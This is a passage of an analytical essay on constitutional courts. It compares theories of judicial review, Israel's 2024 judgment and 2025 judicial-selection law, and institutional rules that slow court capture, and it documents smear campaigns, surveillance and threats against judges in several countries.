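Israel's 120-member parliament passed two Basic Laws on rights in 1992, one of them by 32 votes to 21. Hirschl attributes them to a secular elite, mostly of European origin, that was losing ground to religious parties and to Jews from the Middle East and North Africa. Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, after Quebec's separatists had won a provincial election and held a referendum. Hirschl argues that the country's English-speaking establishment wanted national courts to contain such regional challenges. New Zealand's Labour government,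 which had carried out unpopular market reforms, passed a Bill of Rights in 1990, shortly before it lost an election heavily.

New Zealand fits the thesis least well, because its Bill of Rights expressly denies judges the power to strike down statutes. It would have done little to protect an elite that expected to lose. The Canadian Charter also had many supporters outside the establishment, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had wanted a charter since the 1960s. In South Africa, even the African National Congress, which expected to win, wanted a bill of rights. The Constitutional Court later ordered the government to provide medicine that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies, which is not why a propertied elite would have wanted a bill of rights.

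### Ginsburg: courts as insurance

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg offers a rival explanation in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party writing a constitution may not know whether it will win the next election. A strong court will constrain the party in government but protect it in opposition, so the party may accept one as a form of insurance. The less certain each party is of winning, the more willing it should be to accept a strong court.

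Ginsburg compared Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. The politicians who wrote South Korea's 1987 constitution created a powerful court that ordinary citizens could use, at a time when no party could count on winning elections. One party dominated Taiwan for decades, and the court there grew strong only as competition increased. Using data from about 200 countries, Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg later found that electoral competition helps predict when countries adopt constitutional review.

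Hirschl's and Ginsburg's theories overlap, since both involve politicians who fear defeat. Hirschl expects established groups in decline to support courts, while Ginsburg expects support from any party that could plausibly lose. Ginsburg's account better explains why the likely winners in South Africa also agreed.

Both theories imply that a party's opinion of unamendable limits will depend on its electoral prospects. Fidesz barred judges from reviewing the content of amendments when it was in power, but in 2026 it asked them to do so. The German parties that put the Constitutional Court's structure into the constitution in 2024 had all spent time in opposition, as Ginsburg would expect. They were also established parties alarmed by the rise of the AfD, as Hirschl would expect.

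The theories also suggest that a limit will have few defenders in government when the ruling party is confident of staying in power for good. Such a party does not need insurance against losing office, and it can use the court's seats to reward its friends. But defenders' motives don't settle whether a limit is worth keeping. Free elections, for example, are worth keeping even if a politician defends them only because his party needs them to return to office.

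### Israel: the 2024 judgment

Israel is a test case for all these arguments because its constitution is unusually easy to change. The constitution consists of Basic Laws. The Knesset, the single-chamber parliament, passes these laws and can usually amend them by an ordinary majority of those voting. The government normally controls that majority. Such amendments deserve strict review on Roznai's scale.

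In July 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition amended Basic Law: The Judiciary by 64 to 0, in a vote the opposition boycotted. The amendment stopped courts from annulling decisions by the government or its ministers as unreasonable. Six months earlier, judges had relied partly on unreasonableness to remove a minister with several criminal convictions.

The Supreme Court annulled the amendment on 1 January 2024. Twelve of its fifteen justices, including four of the seven who voted to uphold the amendment, held that the court may review Basic Laws in extreme cases. The eight who voted to annul it thought it severely damaged the core of Israel's democracy, since the country has no second chamber or federal states to check a government that controls parliament.

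The result depended on timing. Two of the eight, Esther Hayut and Anat Baron, had retired in October and had three months to finish their pending cases. If the court had ruled a few weeks later, their votes would not have counted, and the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six. The wider majority of twelve is much harder to attribute to chance.

The judgment also shows a gap in the delegation theory. The Knesset both makes and amends Israel's Basic Laws, so the judges could not simply say that it had exceeded a power delegated by someone else. They relied instead on Israel's basic character as a Jewish and democratic state, which they drew from the Declaration of Independence and the existing Basic Laws. Their conclusion may be right, but they had to do more to justify it than they would in a country whose people had adopted a constitution.

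### The 2025 law on choosing judges

In March 2025 the coalition turned to appointments. A committee of nine chooses Israel's judges, and The Jerusalem Post describes how an amendment passed by 67 votes to one would change it:

| | Existing committee | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court justices | Three | Three |
| Ministers | Two | Two |
| Members of the Knesset | Two | Two |
| Other members | Two from the Israel Bar Association | Two jurists, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition |
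| Votes needed for the Supreme Court | Seven | Five, including one from each political side |

Under the existing rules, the three justices can block any candidate for their own court if they vote together. The 2025 law would end that power, but the coalition would still need at least one vote from the opposition's side to appoint judges. If two Supreme Court seats stayed empty for a long time, each side could submit a list of candidates. The other committee members would choose from each list, and if they failed to agree, the side that wrote the list could eventually choose for itself.

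The Bar Association, opposition politicians and civil rights groups were among those who asked the court to annul the law, according to JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee*. Only eleven justices heard the case in June 2026, because the committee had not filled the other four seats. Justice Alex Stein asked whether an ambitious district judge would feel a need to please politicians. Isaac Amit, the court's president, feared that people would identify future justices with the side that chose them.

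The Knesset replied that people already knew which members had supported a judge, and that lawyers who appear before judges should not vote on their promotion. It also argued that the court was asking the wrong question, because judges could annul part of a Basic Law only if the change severely damaged Israel's democratic character, not just because they preferred the old system. This argument largely accepts the 2024 standard. Justice Minister Yariv Levin rejected that standard and declared in June that any intervention by the court in the amendment would be void, according to Walla (2026).

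The Knesset had a good case on the merits. Requiring a vote from the opposition protects a court better than Hungary's rule, under which a party with two-thirds of the seats can fill the court alone. The new system might divide the court into two political camps, but that is different from capture. To annul the law, the justices would have to explain why democracy requires them to keep a joint veto over their successors. They would also be judging their own cause, which would strengthen the complaint that they are empowering themselves.

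### After the election

Voters intervened before the court had annulled anything. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws* reports that in the election of 27 October 2026, Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats and its opponents won 67, including 19 for Arab parties. The winners, led by the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot, could not agree on a government because several of their leaders refused to govern with the Arab parties. But they could pass legislation while Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister.

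On 30 November the Knesset voted 60 to 43, in the first of three readings, to repeal the 2025 law. *Israel Parliament passes key step to overturn Netanyahu’s judicial reform*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, also reports that Eisenkot had until 6 December to form a government, with a possible 14-day extension. The 2025 law was due to take effect with the new Knesset, although Globes (2026) reported in mid-November that it was not yet in force. If the repeal passes, the court may never have to rule on the 2025 law, and the 2024 judgment would remain the only one in which it has annulled a Basic Law amendment.

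The parties then swapped arguments. Levin wrote to the Knesset's legal adviser that the repeal was invalid because its sponsors had rushed it and had not heard his views, and Arab48 (2026) noted that opponents could use these complaints in petitions to the Supreme Court. Five months earlier, Levin had denied that the court could interfere with such an amendment. His new complaint concerned procedure, so he was not strictly contradicting himself, but Hirschl and Ginsburg would both have predicted the change of tone. The new majority had begun work on another Basic Law amendment, to restrict who may become prime minister, and had only an ordinary majority for it.

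These events give some support to Waldron. Israelis disagreed deeply about their courts, and an election gave critics of the 2025 law a chance to repeal it without help from judges. But they got that chance because the coalition had left the voting system unchanged and then lost the election. If an amendment had postponed the election or barred the Arab parties from standing, critics could not have relied on voters to reverse it.

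### Weaker forms of review

A country can let courts review laws without giving them the last word. Canada lets a legislature declare that a statute will operate despite certain Charter rights. The declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, so an election normally takes place before then. Judges in New Zealand can declare that a statute is inconsistent with the Bill of Rights, but the statute stays in force. Waldron directed his argument at strong review and objected much less to such arrangements. A country could adapt either arrangement to the review of amendments.

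A declaration alone would do little against a determined government, as Poland's refusal to publish judgments suggests. A delay would have more effect. The court could suspend an amendment for a year and require parliament to debate the court's objections before voting again. This would have helped in Pakistan, where the 27th Amendment became law within a week. But a party with a secure majority could wait out the year, and a delay does not give anybody outside parliament a say.

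A constitution could also require two-thirds of the judges hearing a case to agree before they annul an amendment. Mexico had a rule close to this in 2024. The table applies a two-thirds requirement to some of the closest and most important votes.

| Case | Votes for the limit | Votes needed | Result with a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| India 1973, basic structure | 7 of 13 | 9 | No basic structure doctrine |
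| Colombia 2010, third term | 7 of 9 | 6 | Referendum law still annulled |
| India 2015, appointments commission | 4 of 5 | 4 | Amendment still annulled |
| Mexico 2024, elected judges | 7 of 11 | 8 | Amendment stands, as it did |
| Israel 2024, reasonableness | 8 of 15 | 10 | Amendment stands |

The supermajority rule would have prevented judges from making large claims by a single vote, which meets part of Waldron's complaint. It would not have stopped the Indian judges from defending their control of appointments, because judges tend to agree about threats to their own powers. It would also make courts easier to capture. A government that wants to protect its amendments on a fifteen-member court normally needs eight friendly judges, but under a two-thirds rule it needs only six. The rule therefore suits a country where people worry more about ambitious judges than about a ruling party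 controlling the court.

The most promising proposal is a second vote after an election. Sweden already requires parliament to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. Elsewhere, if a court thinks an amendment destroys a basic principle, it could suspend the amendment until a newly elected parliament passes it again by the required majority. This would let judges force politicians to face the voters without letting them overrule the voters afterwards.

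In Israel, this would have suspended the 2023 amendment until the coalition lost its majority. It would have achieved less in Hungary, where Fidesz regained two-thirds of the seats in 2014 and could have confirmed the Fourth Amendment after a delay of about a year. Many Hungarians would have considered that fair, even though the electoral system gave the winner extra seats. El Salvador is a harder case because most voters wanted Bukele to stay. A second vote would probably have confirmed his re-election, and voters who later wanted to remove him would have depended on judges and electoral officials he controlled.

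For this reason, the suspended amendment must not affect the intervening election. Voters would need to choose the new parliament under the old electoral rules, with the old judges still in office. Parliament must also hold its first vote on the amendment before the campaign. El Salvador's Assembly first voted to abolish the two-Assembly rule two months after voters had elected its successor.

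## Appointment, tenure and size rules that slow a takeover

A second vote after an election helps only if the judges who asked for it are still in office, so it matters how quickly a government can replace them. The table compares nine cases in which a government won, or might have won, control of its country's highest constitutional court. "Friendly" is a rough term, because judges sometimes vote against the people who chose them.

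| Country | Route to control | Votes needed | Time from first step to a friendly majority | What stopped or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1973–77 | Passing over senior judges for Chief Justice | None; the government chose | Unclear; four of five judges backed it in a key case after three years | Voters, in 1977 |
| Colombia, 2002–10 | Ordinary appointments under a long-serving president | A Senate majority, choosing from lists of three | Not reached in over seven years | Other courts wrote two-thirds of the lists |
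| Hungary, from 2010 | New nomination rule, four more seats | Two-thirds of one chamber | Almost three years | A new two-thirds majority, from 2026 |
| Honduras, 2012 | Dismissal of four of five judges | Congress voted 97 to 31, with doubtful authority | One night | Nothing |
| Poland, from 2015 | Electing judges to occupied seats, refusing oaths | A simple majority and the president | About 13 months | New judges since 2026, still disputed |
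| El Salvador, 2021 | Dismissal of all five judges | Two-thirds of one chamber | One evening | Nothing |
| Mexico, 2024–25 | Ending all terms and electing a new court | Two-thirds of both chambers and most states | One year | Nothing so far |
| Pakistan, 2024–25 | Hand-picked benches, then a new court | Two-thirds of both houses | About 13 months | Nothing so far |
| Israel, from 2023 | A new committee to choose judges | A majority of those voting | Not reached | Voters, in 2026 |

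The size of a government's majority does not explain how long it took to capture the court. Fidesz could lawfully change any rule in Hungary, but it left the sitting constitutional judges in place and added its own as seats opened, which took almost three years. PiS had only a bare majority in Poland and took about 13 months, breaking the rules that stood in its way. In Honduras and El Salvador, legislators dismissed the judges, and the new ones were in place by the next morning.

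### How long it takes to fill eight seats

On a court of 15 judges with evenly staggered 12-year terms, 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 seats fall vacant each year, or one about every ten months. A faction with no allies on the court needs eight seats for a majority, which takes 8 ÷ 1.25 = 6.4 years even if it chooses every new judge. It fills only five seats in a four-year parliament, so it has to win another election while judges it did not choose still hold the other ten.

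Now suppose the faction already has four allies on the court. If it waits for vacancies, it needs four more seats, which takes 3.2 years as long as none of the departing judges is its own. If it can add seats, eight new judges give it an immediate majority of 12 on a court of 23. In general, a faction with *a* allies on a court of *n* judges needs more than *n* − 2*a* new seats. With no allies, it would have to add 16 and more than double the court, which would be hard to pass off as a response to workload. Each ally it gains through ordinary appointments reduces the number of new seats it needs by two, so packing becomes easier to disguise the longer the faction has been in office.

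Lowering the retirement age can give a faction a majority with fewer new judges than adding seats would. Suppose the faction holds four of 15 seats, four of the other eleven judges are over 65, and parliament lowers the age limit from 70 to 65. The faction fills the four vacancies and holds eight seats. It would have to add and fill eight new seats to get the same one-vote majority, because a new seat gives it a vote without taking one from the other side. The lower limit tends to spare the faction's own judges, who are usually the most recent appointees and so tend to be younger, and the government can present the change as pension reform.

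### Seats and terms

Many legislatures can change the size of their highest court by ordinary statute, as the US Congress can. Writing the number into the constitution, as Germany did in 2024, prevents a simple majority from changing it. The number needs protection against reductions as well as increases. In the example, abolishing eight of the opponents' seats would leave the faction with four judges out of seven. Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, note that scholars have only recently begun to count such reductions as packing.

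Fixing the number of seats also gives little protection if a statute can change how many judges must hear a case or agree on a ruling. PiS changed both in Poland, and the Venice Commission concluded that these rules and others would have made the tribunal "ineffective", The Independent reported in 2016.

The Venice Commission's general advice is to put a constitutional court's composition, jurisdiction and judges' tenure in the constitution, out of the governing party's reach. The advice is in its updated *Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), a list of questions for judging a country's legal system. This version, adopted in December 2025, is the first to treat constitutional review as a separate subject, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission adopts its Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025).

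The checklist recommends long, non-renewable terms, and the length slows the replacement of judges. If the 15 judges in the example served nine years instead of twelve, a faction would need 4.8 years to fill eight seats, not 6.4. Tisza's return to nine-year terms in Hungary therefore makes the court somewhat easier for a future government to take over. But long terms also make capture slower to reverse, because if a party fills eight seats just before losing power, its successor faces the same wait to fill eight of its own.

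The checklist adds that if a country shortens judges' terms, the change should apply only to judges appointed afterwards. This would almost completely prevent a government from removing sitting judges by lowering the retirement age. Hungary's 2026 amendment, which made four sitting judges leave at 70, did not follow this advice, though the checklist accepts exceptions to security of tenure that are proportionate and meet a pressing need to restore the rule of law.

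Staggered vacancies let successive parliaments each choose some of the judges, but the pattern can easily break down. When Poland's coalition left seats empty and then elected six judges on one day, it created six nine-year terms that should end at roughly the same time, so whoever governs in 2035 may get six seats at once. Albania's constitution prevents this by ending a late appointee's term when a punctual appointee's would have ended (Venice Commission 2020). A party that delays an appointment therefore shortens its own judge's term.

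### Who chooses the judges

Dividing appointments among several bodies can slow a takeover more than long terms do. In Italy, the president, parliament and the highest courts each choose five of the 15 constitutional judges. If a court with 12-year terms used this system, a faction that controlled only parliament could never fill more than five seats. If it also controlled the presidency, it could fill ten, but only 0.83 of those seats would fall vacant each year on average, so it would need 9.6 years to fill the eight seats that make a majority.

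That calculation assumes the third body stays independent. In Georgia the president, parliament and the Supreme Court each choose three constitutional judges. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, gained control of the council that nominates Supreme Court judges, so it could influence all nine appointments with a cooperative president. Colombia's system held up better under Álvaro Uribe because the two other courts that drew up lists of candidates chose their own members.

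A supermajority requirement forces a party to find support among its opponents for each candidate. The checklist suggests two-thirds or three-fifths when parliament elects the judges. This fails if one party holds that many seats, as Fidesz did and Tisza does. Some scholars would therefore also limit the governing parties to nominating half of the court, however many seats they have won. Under that rule, Fidesz could have rejected the opposition's candidates but could not have replaced them with its own.

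### Removal, oaths and publication

These rules do not help if a legislature can dismiss judges in an evening. Under the checklist, the grounds for removal should be narrow and precise, and the constitutional court itself should make the final decision, ideally by a qualified majority of its sitting judges. El Salvador's judges ruled against their own dismissal but were removed anyway, and on a captured court, leaving the decision to the court lets the appointees protect one another.

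Officials can also defeat a court by doing nothing, as when Poland's president did not swear in elected judges and its prime minister did not publish judgments. Rules that need no official's cooperation are therefore safer. Under the checklist, publishing rulings should not depend on the government or any other political body, so a judgment could take effect when the court posts it on its own website. A constitution could also provide that elected judges take office on a fixed date, with or without a ceremony.

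Such judges also need cases. In 2026, the head of Poland's tribunal refused to assign any to four newly elected judges. The checklist includes clear rules for assigning cases to panels and for deciding who runs a court when no president has been elected in time. A fixed rota would be enough for assigning cases, and seniority for choosing the acting head. Both rules would have made it harder for Julia Przyłębska to become president of the tribunal.

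### Spain's judicial council, 2018 to 2024

A supermajority requirement has the drawback of giving a minority a veto, and a minority that likes the sitting judges may prefer no appointment to a compromise. The best-known case is Spain's General Council of the Judiciary. The council, which is not itself a court, appoints senior judges throughout the country (The Irish Times, 2024) and chooses two of the Constitutional Court's twelve members.

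Spain's constitution gives the council 20 members with five-year terms, besides the Supreme Court's president, who chairs it. Parliament elects eight lawyers by a three-fifths majority. The other twelve members must be judges, but the constitution does not specify who elects them. Judges elected them at first, and conservatives from the Supreme Court dominated the result, according to Groppi in *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils*. After winning the 1982 election, the Socialists used this gap to let parliament elect all 20 members by a three-fifths majority. The Constitutional Court allowed this in 1986 but warned that the parties might divide the places among themselves.

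The conservative Popular Party lost power in 2018, and the term of a council with a conservative majority expired that December. Neither side alone had the three-fifths majority needed to renew it. International IDEA's *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate* (2024) reports that the old members stayed in office. They could therefore still appoint senior judges, and the Popular Party kept much of its influence over the courts for as long as it refused to agree. A news report, *Spain's socialists and conservatives end dispute over judicial posts*, describes the party as trying to preserve the council's conservative majority.

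In March 2021 parliament restricted what a council could do after its term expired, which reduced the benefit of stalling. But the deadlock continued, vacancies on the senior courts went unfilled, and litigants waited longer for their cases to be decided. In April 2024 the European Association of Judges and the board of the ENCJ, a network of Europe's judicial councils, warned in a joint statement that the deadlock was impairing the appointment of judges, according to Latvia's judicial council (Tieslietu padome, 2024).

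The Popular Party also argued from principle. From April 2021 it demanded that judges elect the twelve judicial members themselves before any renewal, as European standards recommend. According to a 2024 analysis on Verfassungsblog, the party had pursued a different reform while in government in 2013, and it changed its position because it believes most judges are conservative. The rule can be sound even if the party demanded it out of self-interest.

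From January 2024 the European Commission (2024) mediated between the parties. It had recommended renewing the council first and reforming how its members were elected immediately after, which gave each side part of what it wanted. The parties agreed on 25 June, when the old members, elected for five years, had served for more than ten. According to The Diplomat in Spain, the two parties chose the new members jointly and required a three-fifths majority of the council for important decisions. That majority makes it harder for one side's nominees to act alone, but it also moves the risk of deadlock into the council.

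The new council had six months to propose a better way of electing its judicial members, and it proposed two. Judges would either elect the members directly or elect a pool three times as large as the number of places, from which parliament would choose. Groppi reports that the Venice Commission backed direct election in October 2025 and rejected a final vote by parliament, even one requiring a qualified majority. The Commission also warned that judges' associations can act for political parties, and wanted measures to help candidates who belong to none.

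### Breaking a deadlock

Any rule for breaking a deadlock changes what each side gains by refusing to compromise:

| If parliament cannot agree | Who gains by refusing |
|---|---|
| The old judge stays until a successor arrives | The side whose judges already hold the seats |
| A smaller majority is enough in a later vote | A government that can reach the smaller number alone |
| Another body chooses | The side that expects to like its choice |
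| A lottery among qualified candidates | Neither side, unless it controls the list |

The checklist recommends that judges stay until their successors arrive, because a court without a quorum cannot decide cases. On the imaginary 15-member court, a party that blocked every appointment would leave fewer judges than a quorum of 11 in four years. Letting judges stay prevents this, but Spain's experience shows the drawback. It also matters who adopts the rule. HRA's *Venice Commission* (2026), a newsletter from the Montenegrin group Human Rights Action, describes a draft law that would keep judges past their terms only if they wished to stay and the court needed them to reach a majority of all its judges. The Venice Commission itself preferred an automatic extension. Human Rights Action had challenged existing laws of this kind because Montenegro's constitution limits judges to 12 years and no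 one had amended it. Its objection is sound, because a simple majority that can extend terms by statute can keep the judges it likes.

Lowering the threshold is the riskiest remedy for deadlock, because a governing party that knows it will later need only half the votes has no reason to bargain now. In 2026 a Moldovan law cut one parliamentary threshold from three-fifths to a simple majority. IPRE's *Amicus curiae cu privire la controlul constitutionalitatii prevederilor* (2026) argued that this went against the Venice Commission's advice to keep a qualified majority in every round. A smaller reduction protects the opposition better but may not end the deadlock. Montenegro requires two-thirds in the first vote and three-fifths in the second, but its Constitutional Court was still blocked for almost six months, until parliament reached a consensus on the sixth attempt, according to Institut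 Alternativa.

In Albania, a council ranks the candidates, and if none of the top three wins three-fifths of the vote in parliament, the candidate ranked first gets the seat. This ends the deadlock quickly, but it makes the council the obvious target for a faction that wants to control the court. A lottery among the top three would be harder to exploit because neither side could count on winning it, and parties that dislike that uncertainty would have a reason to compromise first. Chance would sometimes pick the weakest of three acceptable candidates, but that seems better than an empty seat or a judge who stays on indefinitely.

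### What the data show

Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), compared constitutional texts with measures of how independent courts were in practice. The formal protections they studied included declarations of judicial independence, secure salaries, long tenure, and rules on selection and removal. They found that only the rules on selection and removal made a difference, and that these worked in combination. El Salvador shows why both are needed, since its legislature could elect constitutional judges only with a two-thirds majority, but the same majority could dismiss them. The legal scholar Vicki Jackson similarly treats selection, tenure and removal as parts of one package in *Packages of judicial independence*.

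The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions check the executive. The result for authoritarian regimes is surprising. Formal rules may add less in democracies because a free press and competitive elections already protect judges there.

These findings rely largely on experts' ratings, because researchers cannot observe independence directly. A court that never rules against the government may be captured, or the government may be obeying the law. Countries whose politicians already respect judges may be more likely to adopt good rules, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. An average across many countries is also a poor guide to what one determined party will do. Poland's constitutional judges had strong protection against removal in 2015, but PiS took over the tribunal without dismissing any.

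Other studies give reasons to doubt that taking appointments away from politicians is enough. Nuno Garoupa and Ginsburg found no evidence that it makes judges more independent. In Italy, where the highest courts choose a third of the constitutional judges, Lucia Pellegrina, Garoupa and Veronica Grembi still found a link between rulings in controversial cases and the political leanings of the court's majority. The Venice Commission's preference for councils in which judges elect at least half the members therefore rests more on experience and principle than on statistics. It is still reasonable where one party controls parliament, since the alternative is to let that party choose.

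### Simple majorities and amending majorities

A simple majority can lawfully change any rule that exists only in a statute. In Germany that includes the two-thirds requirement for electing judges, and in Poland it included nearly all of the tribunal's procedure. If the constitution sets the number of seats, the length of terms, the appointing bodies, the threshold for election and the grounds for removal, a party with 51 per cent has to wait for vacancies or openly break the law. Breaking the law can still work if other officials help, as Poland's president helped PiS.

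None of these rules binds a majority that can amend the constitution, such as those in Hungary and Mexico. Long and staggered terms still slow such a majority if it is unwilling to dismiss sitting judges, which is the main reason Fidesz's takeover took so long.

A narrow unamendable rule might add to that delay by providing that no change to the number, selection or tenure of judges takes effect until after the next general election. The rule would also have to protect itself from repeal. A court could apply it by checking dates, as with Greece's five-year gap between amendments, without deciding what democracy requires. In Hungary, most of the judges in 2011 had been appointed before the takeover and could have enforced it. Fidesz would have had to agree with the opposition on every new judge until 2014. It won two-thirds of the seats again that year, so it would still have got its way,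 but voters would have seen the plan first. The same rule would have made Tisza wait until 2030 to change how Hungary chooses its judges.

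## Smears, surveillance and threats against judges

Rules on seats and terms make judges harder to replace, but a faction can still put pressure on judges in office. It needs no vote in parliament to discredit a judge or a candidate, collect private information to use as leverage, or make judges afraid for themselves and their families.

A smear against a judge or judicial candidate works mainly by influencing other people. Legislators may refuse to elect the candidate, colleagues may press the judge to resign, and voters may care less when the government later ignores the court. These outcomes are usually public, but the smear is rarely their only possible cause.

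A judge who is blackmailed may change a vote or retire early to keep a debt or an affair secret. If the blackmail works, the judgment contains ordinary legal reasons and outsiders learn nothing, so the known cases are mostly those that failed or in which somebody talked. Surveillance can also help a government without blackmail, because ministers who know how the judges intend to vote can rewrite a law before the ruling.

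Fear can also change a judge's vote or persuade a good lawyer to turn down a nomination, but both effects are hard to measure. Comparing the rulings of judges who were threatened with those of judges who were not can mislead, because threats tend to follow controversial rulings, and the threatened judges are often the ones who have already shown they will rule against the government. There is also no record of the people who decided not to become judges.

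### Wiretaps on Colombia's Supreme Court

During Álvaro Uribe's presidency, Colombia's Supreme Court was prosecuting members of Congress, many of them his allies, for ties to right-wing paramilitary groups. Investigations by Iván Velásquez, an assistant judge at the court, sent at least 45 members of Congress to prison, including Uribe's cousin, according to Colombia Reports. In 2009 it emerged that the DAS, an intelligence agency that answered to the president, had been spying on the court.

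Colombia's Supreme Court convicted María del Pilar Hurtado, a former head of the DAS, in February 2015. She had ordered illegal wiretaps on the court's own judges, opposition politicians and the mayor of Bogotá. Prosecutors wanted 20 years and the court gave her 14, NDTV reported. Uribe's former chief of staff, Bernardo Moreno, got eight years for seeking the illegal intelligence. The court said both had acted with Uribe's acquiescence, according to Fox News, but he denies knowing about it. FIDH's *Colombia* (2017) records that an earlier DAS director, Jorge Noguera, got 94 months in 2017 for his part in the agency's illegal surveillance.

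The Corte Suprema de Justicia (2015) based its jurisdiction partly on Article 235 of the constitution, which assigns it the trials of certain senior officials. The judges were therefore deciding a case in which their own court was a victim. This was uncomfortable, but lower-court judges would have been easier to intimidate.

The convictions show that officials spied on the judges, but not that the spying changed a ruling. The court went on jailing Uribe's allies, which suggests that the spying did not sway the judges as a group. An individual judge may still have softened a judgment because of it, but only that judge would know. The punishment came five years after Uribe left office, so it did little to protect the judges while he governed.

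### The smear operation against Polish judges

In August 2019 the Polish news site Onet published messages between Łukasz Piebiak, the deputy justice minister, and a pro-government activist known as Little Emi. Their plans included sending anonymous accusations against Krystian Markiewicz, according to EUobserver. Markiewicz led Iustitia, a judges' association that opposed the PiS government's changes to the courts. Piebiak then resigned.

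Little Emi's real name was Emilia Szmydt. ruleoflaw.pl's *Hater Scandal* explains that she learned sensitive facts about judges through her husband, a judge who worked in the justice ministry. ruleoflaw.pl's *Why did the Polish deputy minister of justice resign?* reports that the campaign also targeted Małgorzata Gersdorf, the First President of the Supreme Court. Verfassungsblog (2021) describes how a Twitter account called KastaWatch published documents from judges' confidential files, including inspections of their work and details of their private lives.

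In July 2019 the participants were preparing a media strategy against Waldemar Żurek, another critic of the government. One of them wrote that they needed more information to avoid making him look like a martyr, and suggested accusing him of receiving allowances he had not earned and failing to pay tax on a tractor. Small accusations like these are useful in a smear campaign because they sound plausible and take a long time to disprove.

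In June 2026 Poland's data protection authority fined Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister at the time of the affair, 100,000 zlotys (about €23,600). According to Polskie Radio's *Former Polish justice minister fined over misuse of judges’ data* (2026), the authority found that the ministry had failed to protect its personnel files, which included information on judges' health and political views, and that somebody had used the ministry's own internet address to create one of the accounts that posted sensitive material. The ministry had originally said that an internal inquiry found no leak. The authority then sought evidence from prosecutors for years and received it only in December 2024.

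Prosecutors count 21 judges as victims. Piebiak and other judges linked to the affair deny wrongdoing and say the published messages were false and manipulated. The fine was for the ministry's failure to protect the data, so it does not settle whether any of them committed a crime.

The smears did not silence the best-known targets. Żurek is now justice minister, and in 2026 the Sejm elected Markiewicz to the Constitutional Tribunal. But both had colleagues and journalists ready to defend them. A judge in a small town who saw a colleague's personnel file on Twitter might have decided to stay out of the dispute, though no one has measured how many did.

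### Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf's failed election

Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by the SPD, was among the candidates for Germany's Constitutional Court in the July 2025 vote that the coalition called off. In the days before the vote, far-right media and social media accounts portrayed her as an extremist. One claim, that she wanted to legalise abortion until birth, was false, as the civil liberties group Humanistische Union pointed out in an open letter. Far-right media also accused her of plagiarism, apparently without basis. Humanistische Union traced how that accusation reached CDU/CSU members of parliament, after which the coalition postponed the vote. She withdrew her candidacy in August.

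Researchers interviewed for DW's *How far-right social media impacted Germany's highest court* (2025) blamed the online campaign. The journalist Deniz Yücel disagreed, arguing in APuZ's *Propaganda und Desinformation* (2025) that the affair does not illustrate the destructive power of disinformation, and that talk about disinformation no longer depends on actual cases of it. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, spoke of an orchestrated campaign, and members of parliament demanded her evidence in a formal question to the government (Bundestag).

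Yücel has a point, because many conservatives had honest reasons to vote against her. She had argued for legalising abortion in the early months of pregnancy, and a member of parliament could oppose that without believing anything false. Judges also need two-thirds of the votes, so a fairly small group of defectors could block her election. The plagiarism claim may have been a convenient excuse for party leaders who had already lost control of their members.

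The other SPD candidate, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, also came under attack, but the Bundestag elected her that September. Her case also suggests that a smear needs some existing opposition to be effective. The campaign probably did hurt Brosius-Gersdorf's candidacy, because it spread false claims among undecided members just before a close vote, but nobody can say how many votes it changed.

More than 300 legal scholars protested in Verfassungsblog's *Stellungnahme zur Causa „Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf“* (2025) that the treatment of Brosius-Gersdorf could damage her and the institutions involved. The affair may also give professors with strong published views more reason to refuse a nomination, and give parties more reason to nominate someone who has written little.

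### Threats against federal judges in the United States

The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* gives figures for threats against federal judges by fiscal year. Fiscal years begin on 1 October, and the 2026 figures run to 15 June.

| Fiscal year | Different judges threatened | Threats to judges | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 302 | 403 | 1,362 |
| 2023 | 455 | 630 | 1,060 |
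| 2024 | 379 | 509 | 822 |
| 2025 | 396 | 564 | 807 |
| 2026 (part) | 266 | 347 | 477 |

About one in ten of the roughly 2,600 active judges received a threat in the first eight and a half months of fiscal 2026. The number of threats rose in 2025 but stayed below the 2023 level. At the pace so far, 2026 would end with about 490 threats. The apparent sharp drop in 2022 mostly reflects a change in what the Marshals counted, because the 2021 total of 4,511 in CNN's *Judges Targeted Fast Facts* (2026) includes "inappropriate communications".

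The courts' administrators describe a worse trend. They told Congress in March 2026 that security incidents of "significant concern" had risen 57 per cent in fiscal 2025 and were on track to rise again. Both sets of figures can be right if the incidents are becoming more serious but not more numerous. According to Inkstick, Justice Elena Kagan told the Senate in July that the Supreme Court's police expected threats against the justices to rise 38 per cent in 2026.

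Two groups of researchers published interviews with judges on 31 August 2026. One judge told the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, that after someone posted the floor plan of their home online, they built a safe room and drilled their family on what to do about an intruder (The Daily Record's *Dozens of federal judges describe intensifying threats in new report* (2026)). The judge also received more than 700 threatening calls after hearing an immigration case involving the Trump administration. Other judges have received pizzas they did not order, sent to show that a stranger knows their address. Those sent to John McConnell, a federal judge, came in the name of Daniel Anderl, whom a lawyer shot dead in 2020 at the home of his mother, also a federal judge. Slater's *This federal judge ruled against Trump. Then the threats began* (2026) reports that McConnell also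 received 400 threatening calls and emails.

The most direct evidence about rulings comes from the second study, in which researchers from New York University and Berkeley interviewed 34 judges. One judge considered a different ruling out of fear for their family, agonised for nearly an hour, and then followed the law (ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026)). Fear can therefore enter a judge's reasoning, but the interviews cannot establish how often it decides a case, because a judge who had given in would have little reason to tell a researcher. John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle, told CBS News that the danger also worries people with young children who are thinking of becoming judges.

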